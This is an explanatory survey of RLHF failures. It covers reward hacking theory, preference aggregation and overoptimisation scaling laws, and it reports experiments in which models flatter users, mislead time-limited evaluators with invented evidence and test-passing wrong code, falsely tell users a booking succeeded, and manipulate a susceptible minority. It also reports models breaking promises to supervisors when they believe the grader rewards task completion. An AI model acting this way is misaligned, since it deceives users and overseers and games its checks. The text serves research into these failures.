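A learned reward can differ from what people want, for example by favouring agreement. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect reward is safe to optimise. They call a proxy reward hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, training that raises it never lowers the true reward, whatever path it takes.

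They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot just chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in that choice can raise the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. In this example, a proxy can safely ignore some rooms only if their combined value is no more than that of any single room it rewards.

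Even this limited safety disappears when a policy can act at random, as a language model does when it samples its responses. Suppose a good, a fair and a bad response have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the fair response has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives the good and bad responses half the time each averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

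Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Across all policies that can randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so scores every policy the same. For responses to a single prompt, ranking every policy as the true reward does means the proxy must equal the true reward, apart from a change of scale and zero point. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered. A reward model fitted to people's choices will almost certainly not meet this condition.

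A proxy can be hackable under this definition without leading to any hacking. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, even if the loss is tiny or training would never go from one to the other. It also counts very good policies with a low proxy score, which are harmless because training is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They advise limiting how far training optimises a learned reward, as the KL penalty does, and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

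*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking closer to what a developer would worry about. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy, and it counts hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In a simulation where self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, for example, a policy hacks its reward if the true result is worse than with typical human driving. An imperfect proxy can therefore be safe by this standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard for a method of correcting a proxy with feedback, and proves under its assumptions that optimising the repaired reward cannot make the policy worse than the starting policy. The guarantee covers average true reward, so it does not exclude harm on particular prompts.

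### What a single reward does with disagreement

The results so far concern an imperfect proxy for a single true reward. But people who want different things have no single true reward, and the labelers in OpenAI's InstructGPT trial disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons. Suppose labelers compare each pair of three responses, A, B and C, equally often, and 60% of the labelers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A.

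| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | −0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.55 |

A majority of labelers prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. The fitted Bradley-Terry reward is still highest for B, so with enough optimisation the policy will give B almost every time. The fitted model also predicts that 42% of labelers would choose A over B, but 60% do.

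This happens because fitting the model by minimising the loss makes the total number of wins that the reward predicts for each response equal the number it actually had. Rewards therefore follow average win rates, and B gains because every labeler ranks it above C. If C had been left out of the comparisons, A would have received a higher reward than B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that whenever the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rates. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to each option's place on every ballot. They call the missing information hidden context. It can be the labeler's identity, mood or mistakes, or the instructions the labeler was following.

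B might be a sensible compromise, because A is the last choice of 40% of the labelers. The more serious problem is that comparisons do not record how much anyone cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 9.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons go against it, so the learned reward ranks mentioning it below leaving it out.

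The fitted reward orders responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every response, independently of one another. A grant that is vital to a few people and a nuisance to everyone else breaks this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They do not conclude that developers should always give strong feelings more weight, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

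Labelers, like voters, can manipulate the Borda count. If everyone in the majority above pretended to rank C over B, B's average win rate would drop to 40% and A would win. Just over a third of the majority doing this would be enough for A to win.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that response. They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which labelers judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models received no information about which standard applied. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to bypass a model's safety training) above a safe response.

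| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score takes a value near the bottom of a response's range, so it penalises responses that do well by one standard and badly by the other. It roughly halved the error rate of the standard model but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. Modelling the range did not help by itself, and the average score did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. A second version, which describes the range by a mean and a variance, reduced the error rate only to 20.3%. These tests also covered only reward models, not policies trained on them.

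Caution suits this dataset because harmfulness is a good reason to reject a helpful response. It would be less useful to the students who need the grant, because if most users dislike information that a few need badly, a score taken from the bottom of the range will penalise that information even more.

### Rules that respect unanimity and majorities

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests learned rewards against two conditions that any reasonable voting rule should meet. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank one response above another whenever every voter prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it. The fitted reward in the A, B, C example above fails the majority condition because it puts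 B first, while the majority's preferences give the ranking A, B, C.

The Borda count at least satisfies Pareto optimality. But this assumes a reward model that can give every response any score. A real reward model has to generalise from a limited set of features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of each response's features. They prove that fitting this reward with Bradley-Terry, or with a broad family of similar loss functions, violates both conditions.

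Their counterexample has six responses with two features each, arranged as three pairs of near-twins. A majority of voters ranks the pairs in one order and a minority ranks them in the reverse order. All voters agree only that one response, c′, is better than its twin, c. Because of the disagreement over the pairs, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, where c′ is slightly below c. The fitted reward therefore ranks c above c′, although every voter prefers c′. Other weights on the same features would have reproduced the majority's entire ranking, so the error comes from the loss and not from inadequate features.

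The practical importance of this result is hard to judge. In the example, the voters unanimously prefer one of two almost identical responses, and the rewards of the two also differ very little. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not look for such violations in working reward models.

Ge and colleagues show that a loss based only on which response the majority prefers in each pair satisfies majority consistency, but that no rule using this information alone can guarantee Pareto optimality when rewards are weighted sums of features. They therefore design a rule that treats unanimous preferences as fixed constraints. It scores each response by the number of rivals it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each place the highest-scoring remaining response that the features and constraints allow. In the example with A, B and C, it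 ranks A first. The rule meets both conditions and runs efficiently as a series of linear programs.

Later papers look for methods closer to ordinary reward fitting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) sets up linear programs whose solutions are rewards rather than rankings. When majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method breaks it by dropping some of them, but never a unanimous one. Any solution satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and ranks first any response that beats all the others by majority. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the first two of these conditions for rewards fitted with a loss, and allows each voter to have compared only some of the responses, as real labelers do.

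All of these conditions concern the order of the rewards, but the tuned policy also depends on their sizes because it weights each response by $e^{\lambda r}$. Two rewards that rank every response identically can produce quite different policies at the same pressure, so satisfying the conditions does not determine how the policy will behave.

### How much average benefit RLHF can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people are when a method aggregates their preferences badly, which none of these conditions does. Its measure, called distortion, is the average benefit of the best available policy divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users could get only a fifth of the possible benefit.

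In their model, each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and each user chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A number $s$ describes how sharply choices follow benefits. The probability that a user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$, where $u$ is the benefit to that user. When each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

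$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With more comparisons per user, the same limit applies to RLHF and many other methods. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this quantity.

| Sharpness $s$ | Chance of choosing a benefit of 1 over 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
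| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Results get worse as people choose more reliably, because hesitation carries information about how strongly they prefer a response. A user who picks one response 55% of the time probably cares less than one who picks it 95% of the time. When everyone chooses with near certainty, weak and strong preferences look the same. The proof of the lower limit uses a small minority that gets a benefit of 1 from one particular response, while the majority gets a tiny benefit from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can identify the valuable response.

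The KL penalty can make RLHF much worse, because it may keep the policy away from the responses that the reward model judges most accurately. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with $s$. In their example, most users get a benefit of 1 from response C, $1/s$ from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority benefits only from B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the rewards of A and B depend on how often each beats C. At $s = 10$, a minority of 2 users in 10,000 is enough to give B a higher reward than A, even though A's average benefit is 500 times greater. This error matters only if the policy can't switch to C. If the starting model almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents that switch, and training favours B over A.

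Direct preference optimization has the same distortion in this model, since it shares RLHF's exact solution. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by not assigning a reward to each response. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy within the same KL limit. Those other policies include the best one for the average user, so Nash learning cannot do too much worse than that policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee for every starting model and every choice of which responses to compare.

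In the electorate with A, B and C, Nash learning with no KL limit would always give A, which beats both B and C. Whether A is better than B for the average labeler depends on how much the 40% who rank A last dislike it, which their rankings do not measure. The guarantee limits the worst possible loss but does not ensure the better choice in any given case.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed models come close to them. The exponential result also relies on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Developers can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, as OpenAI did for much of InstructGPT's training. They have less control over it when they reuse a reward model that someone else trained, as Amazon's researchers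 did for Rufus-Air.

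## Experiments that expose failures of preference tuning

Since 2022, experiments have measured several failures of RLHF, such as models flattering users or exploiting faulty rewards, mostly in single models. Mathematical results describe what RLHF does at its exact optimum or in the worst case, so they don't show how often a trained model fails in these ways.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the known problems by where they arise: in the human feedback, in the reward model, in the policy, or in training the last two together. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Of their 23 problems, 13 are tractable and 10 fundamental. The reward model comes off worst, with four fundamental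 problems out of five. These are the problems that the experiments below bear on most directly:

| Problem | Where it arises | Judgment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have biases that a model can pander to | Human feedback | Tractable |
| People can be misled into approving bad work | Human feedback | Fundamental |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Reward model | Fundamental |
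| Responses become less varied | Policy | Tractable |
| A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards | Policy | Fundamental |

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two categories is soft, and that better practice can ease even a fundamental problem.

### Agreeing with the user

In 2023 it was unclear how much of the sycophancy in AI assistants came from RLHF. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined possible causes in both finished assistants and the comparisons that developers use for training.

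"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points. When a user challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

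The researchers then took about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had a language model describe how the two responses in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness or tone. They ran a regression on these descriptions to estimate how much each feature affected the labelers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which response the labelers preferred.

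They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with a helpful explanation, it still scored the sycophantic response higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. The amplification theorem requires a bias of this kind for optimisation to increase sycophancy. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it, so RLHF was not the sole cause.

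All these assistants are obsolete, but later models showed the same tendency. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the sycophantic advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training on those ratings would therefore reward sycophancy.

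Developers can reduce sycophancy when they target it. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested in 2026 still often favoured agreement. Sycophancy therefore seems tractable on factual questions, where a developer can check whether the model gave in. It is less clearly tractable in personal advice, where there is often no reference answer. None of these tests measured how readily a model yields to other models.

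### Winning approval for wrong answers

A response can also persuade an evaluator who had no prior opinion. Casper and colleagues describe an early case in which people used two-dimensional images to judge a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the evaluators could not tell the difference.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in text. They used RLHF to train small open models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and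 18 for the programs.

On reading questions, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On programming tasks, they had learned to write incorrect code that passed the evaluators' own tests and was harder to read. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and a detector built for deliberately deceptive models did not work on them. Training reinforced whatever answers the evaluators accepted, and the evaluators accepted some wrong answers more readily than others.

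More time would probably have helped the evaluators, and the study doesn't show how large the effect would be without a time limit. But time pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators had unlimited time to check a model's summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

Since 2024, developers have replaced human judgment with automatic checks for much of mathematics and programming. When the check is complete, there is no human evaluator to persuade. But an incorrect program that passes a weak set of tests still has the same advantage over a correct one as it had in this experiment, and many other tasks have no automatic check.

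### Learning from users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates a developer who trains a model directly on users' ratings of their own conversations. These ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than those from paid labelers, but users rate as they please, while labelers follow instructions.

In one experiment, a language model played users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky habit, or political opinions. The simulated user rated each conversation at the end. The researchers trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process several times. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

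In a second experiment, most users gave low ratings to manipulative responses, while a small minority rewarded them. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation. It manipulated them and behaved normally with everyone else.

Such a model is hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who samples 50 users at random has a 36% chance of picking no susceptible users, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem too. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety data and using an AI judge to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model's manipulation became subtler.

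The study's weakness is that its users and ratings were artificial, and the researchers wrote in the users' susceptibility. It shows that training can find and exploit a small group if the ratings reward it, but gives little evidence of how often real users' ratings do. OpenAI did train on real users' ratings for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

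Some errors come from the reward model itself, and better labelers would not remove them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolated these errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by running the experiment without human labelers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*N* sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

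To describe the curves, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. Two simple formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The score starts at 0 by definition. The coefficient $a$ reflects how much the policy gains as it moves away from the starting model, and $b$ reflects how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain. Both depend on the proxy and take different values for the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but β here is the weight of the KL penalty.)

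Setting the slope to zero gives the distance at which a developer should stop. With best-of-*N* sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

For example, suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$ for best-of-*N* sampling. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Since the divergence for best-of-*N* is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, this corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from more responses would give worse results, even though the proxy would score them higher.

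The researchers chose the best-of-*N* formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, then found that it still predicted the results at 60,000.

Other measurements from the same experiments show which changes help:

- Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ for both methods, so they withstood more optimisation.
- More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size.
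- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
- A stronger KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance. It worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Collecting new comparisons during training is the standard remedy. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then each round contributes $(d/k)\,(a - b\log(d/k))$. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

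$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so the benefit of repetition is $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two adds about $0.69\,bd$, and so does going from two to four. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the experiments tested.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as different kinds of error. They link $a$ to the effect of selecting on a noisy score. If a proxy equals the true reward plus well-behaved noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that happens to be positive, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but doesn't fall. They link $b$ to the fall in true reward, which they think happens mostly because optimisation pushes responses outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, a proxy may reward longer answers because they were better in its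 training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

The policy and the reward model already form a two-model system during training, since the reward model's scores change what the policy writes. Each can look sound by itself, because the reward model predicts preferences well on ordinary responses and the starting policy rarely writes responses that the reward model scores too highly. The failure appears when training optimises the policy against the reward model, so testing the reward model only on the starting policy's responses would miss it.

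The experiment's main limitation is its gold judge, a reward model built on the same family of language models as the proxies. The judge may therefore share errors with the proxies that human evaluators would notice. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

A follow-up study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model. Its gold score was GPT-4's preference for a model's response over a human-written one. The formula from the reinforcement learning work fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 is another imperfect judge, but the curve had the same shape in two quite different experiments.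 Developers still plan around overoptimisation, as Amazon's researchers did when they put a short RLHF stage at the end of Rufus-Air's training.

### Loss of variety

Even a reward that ranks responses correctly can make a policy repetitive. Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores one of them one point above the rest. At an optimisation pressure of $\lambda = 4$, that response's probability rises from 10% to 86%. If all ten had the same score, their probabilities would not change. The loss of variety comes from small differences in score, including those that reflect only a labeler's taste.

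Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with training on demonstrations alone, using 7-billion-parameter models for summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better, and its advantage tended to grow as test prompts became less like the training data. But in summarising, it made repeated responses to the same prompt much more alike in wording and meaning, and responses to different prompts somewhat more alike. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety.

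Developers sometimes want a narrower range of answers. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should always reply "probably", instead of replying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time. Narrowing is harmful when the answer should vary, as in fiction or when describing a range of political views.

Newer models also lose variety after preference tuning, but some of the loss seems reversible. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of it to labelers' preference for familiar text. When they asked models to list several responses with a probability for each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one response at a time. The models could evidently still produce varied text, which supports the judgment that this problem is tractable.

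Similarity between different models may matter more when a system combines them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the responses compared time to a river or a weaver. The study can't show that preference tuning caused this, because developers also share much of their training text. Whatever the cause, a panel of models from several companies may supply fewer independent opinions than it has members.

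### Seeking the grader's approval

Casper and colleagues also consider cases in which every reward is correct but the policy still learns the wrong goal. One such goal could be the approval of the grader, the process that scores a model's output. If the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that pursues approval behaves exactly like one that pursues what the developer intends.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that developed its capabilities, without safety training. Their results therefore concern reinforcement learning more broadly, not human feedback alone. Their experiments used an automatic grader for code.

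They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards change its behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through unintended actions. A boat in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that refrains from cheating on a programming test only because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

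The method changes a model's beliefs and then watches what it does:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents. The documents never show a model acting on the information, since the copy might just imitate it.
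3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks. The difference in how often they write code in a given style shows whose preference they follow.

The documents must also say that users have the opposite preference, because a model trying to help users might otherwise assume that they shared the grader's taste. Putting this information in the prompt instead would not work well, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

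The researchers first used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training.

A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

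| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same model broke its promise almost every time when it believed the grader wanted something else, a problem that an ordinary safety test could miss because the 9% would look reassuring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

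To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. In another version, trained to hack its rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

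The study covers a narrow range of behaviour, mostly in programming, where training pressure is probably strongest. Fine-tuning on the documents also had side effects. In the early version of o3, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The released o3 had further training, so these figures don't describe the model customers used.

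*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) independently applied the method to versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and found no increase in siding with the grader. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in several ways, including their training tasks, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning of this kind always produces reward-seeking. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, believes current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which is a stronger claim than these two experiments can support.

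### Why reward-seeking might spread

If only some training runs produce the trait, developers need to know what sets those runs apart. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test explanations they previously argued about in words. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a toy model, offers one such explanation. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because reasoning about what the grader wants can help on many tasks, whereas a narrower habit helps on only a few.

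Suppose, with invented numbers, that a habit useful on only one task starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, which is useful on every task. Both earn the same reward, and each training step on a task where a habit is useful multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 1,000 steps on a single task, the ratio is still 100 to 1. If the 1,000 steps are instead split equally among ten tasks, each with its own habit, each habit gets 100 steps of growth while reasoning about the grader gets all 1,000. The reasoning's weight relative to each habit grows by a factor of $1.01^{900}$, or about 7,700, so it ends up about 77 times as common as each one.

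In the essay's toy model, enough variety in training lets reasoning about reward dominate by the end, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is almost a straight line when its initial frequency and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales. Real training is more complicated, because specialized habits can also transfer between tasks and guesses about the grader can be wrong. Neither the toy model nor the o3 experiments tested whether a wider range of tasks in a large training run leads to reward-seeking.

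Developers already train models on a wide range of tasks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software engineering, mathematics, science, web search and professional office work. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, and its capabilities were still improving as computing power increased.

The hypothesis is a problem for safety because wider training is also the usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal. Developers add situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, then reward the right behaviour. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work on reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will behave well in the new situations too, and there will be nothing to penalise.

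## Formal reasons why safety in one model need not carry over to a system

A system of models can fail even when each model passes every test on its own, for four separate reasons. First, a model in a system may receive inputs unlike those in its tests. Second, small errors may accumulate, or several models may make the same error. Third, agents may have abilities that are dangerous only in combination. Fourth, agents that faithfully serve different people may leave all of those people worse off.

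### Inputs that come from other models

Developers test a tuned model largely on prompts that people wrote, but a model in a pipeline reads what other models wrote. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the tests, $q(x)$ its probability in the pipeline, and $f(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. If the failure rate is $\varepsilon$ in the tests and $\varepsilon'$ in the pipeline, then

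$$\varepsilon' - \varepsilon = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,f(x) \;\le \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \big(q(x)-p(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(p,q)$$

The inequality holds because $f(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no input in common. The new failure rate is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ plus this distance.

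Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of test prompts, and 30% of test prompts are long. In the pipeline 40% of inputs are long, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance between the two input distributions is 0.1, and adding it to the test failure rate gives an upper bound of 10.1%. The actual rate cannot exceed about 0.13%, because no input is more than a third more common in the pipeline than in the tests. In general, if no input is more than $c$ times as common in the pipeline as in the tests, a test failure rate of $\varepsilon$ implies a pipeline failure rate of at most $c\,\varepsilon$. This second bound can be much tighter, but it applies only if the tests could have produced every input that the pipeline produces.

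Neither bound helps when test prompts and pipeline messages are easy to tell apart. If a program can sort an equal mixture of the two with 95% accuracy, the total variation distance is at least $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$, and the tests guarantee at best that the model fails no more than 90.1% of the time. Such a program would often be easy to write, since agents' messages can contain headers and formats that no customer uses. Adding one fixed header to every message raises the distance to 1, even though the model may ignore the header. A large distance therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the model will fail.

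Developers can shrink the distance between test messages and real ones by testing each model on messages recorded from the pipeline. But those tests go out of date when someone changes a model upstream. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the new messages and the old ones. A divergence of 0.02 can add at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate, but the inequality gives no information once the divergence reaches 2. Picking the best of about 150 responses shifts a model's output by a divergence of about 4, so tuning one model can leave the next without a useful guarantee.

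This is the worst case, in which the new inputs fall exactly where the model is weakest. Real models may do much better. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, for example, RLHF had an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

### Errors that accumulate or coincide

A pipeline of twenty steps works only if every step does. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the pipeline succeeds $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of the time. With a hundred steps, it succeeds 37% of the time. By contrast, a panel of reviewers catches a mistake if any one reviewer notices it. If three reviewers each miss 10% of mistakes independently, the panel misses only 0.1%.

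The assumption of independence matters in both cases, but overlap between errors helps the pipeline and harms the panel:

| | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps: whole pipeline succeeds | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| Three reviewers: all miss the mistake | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

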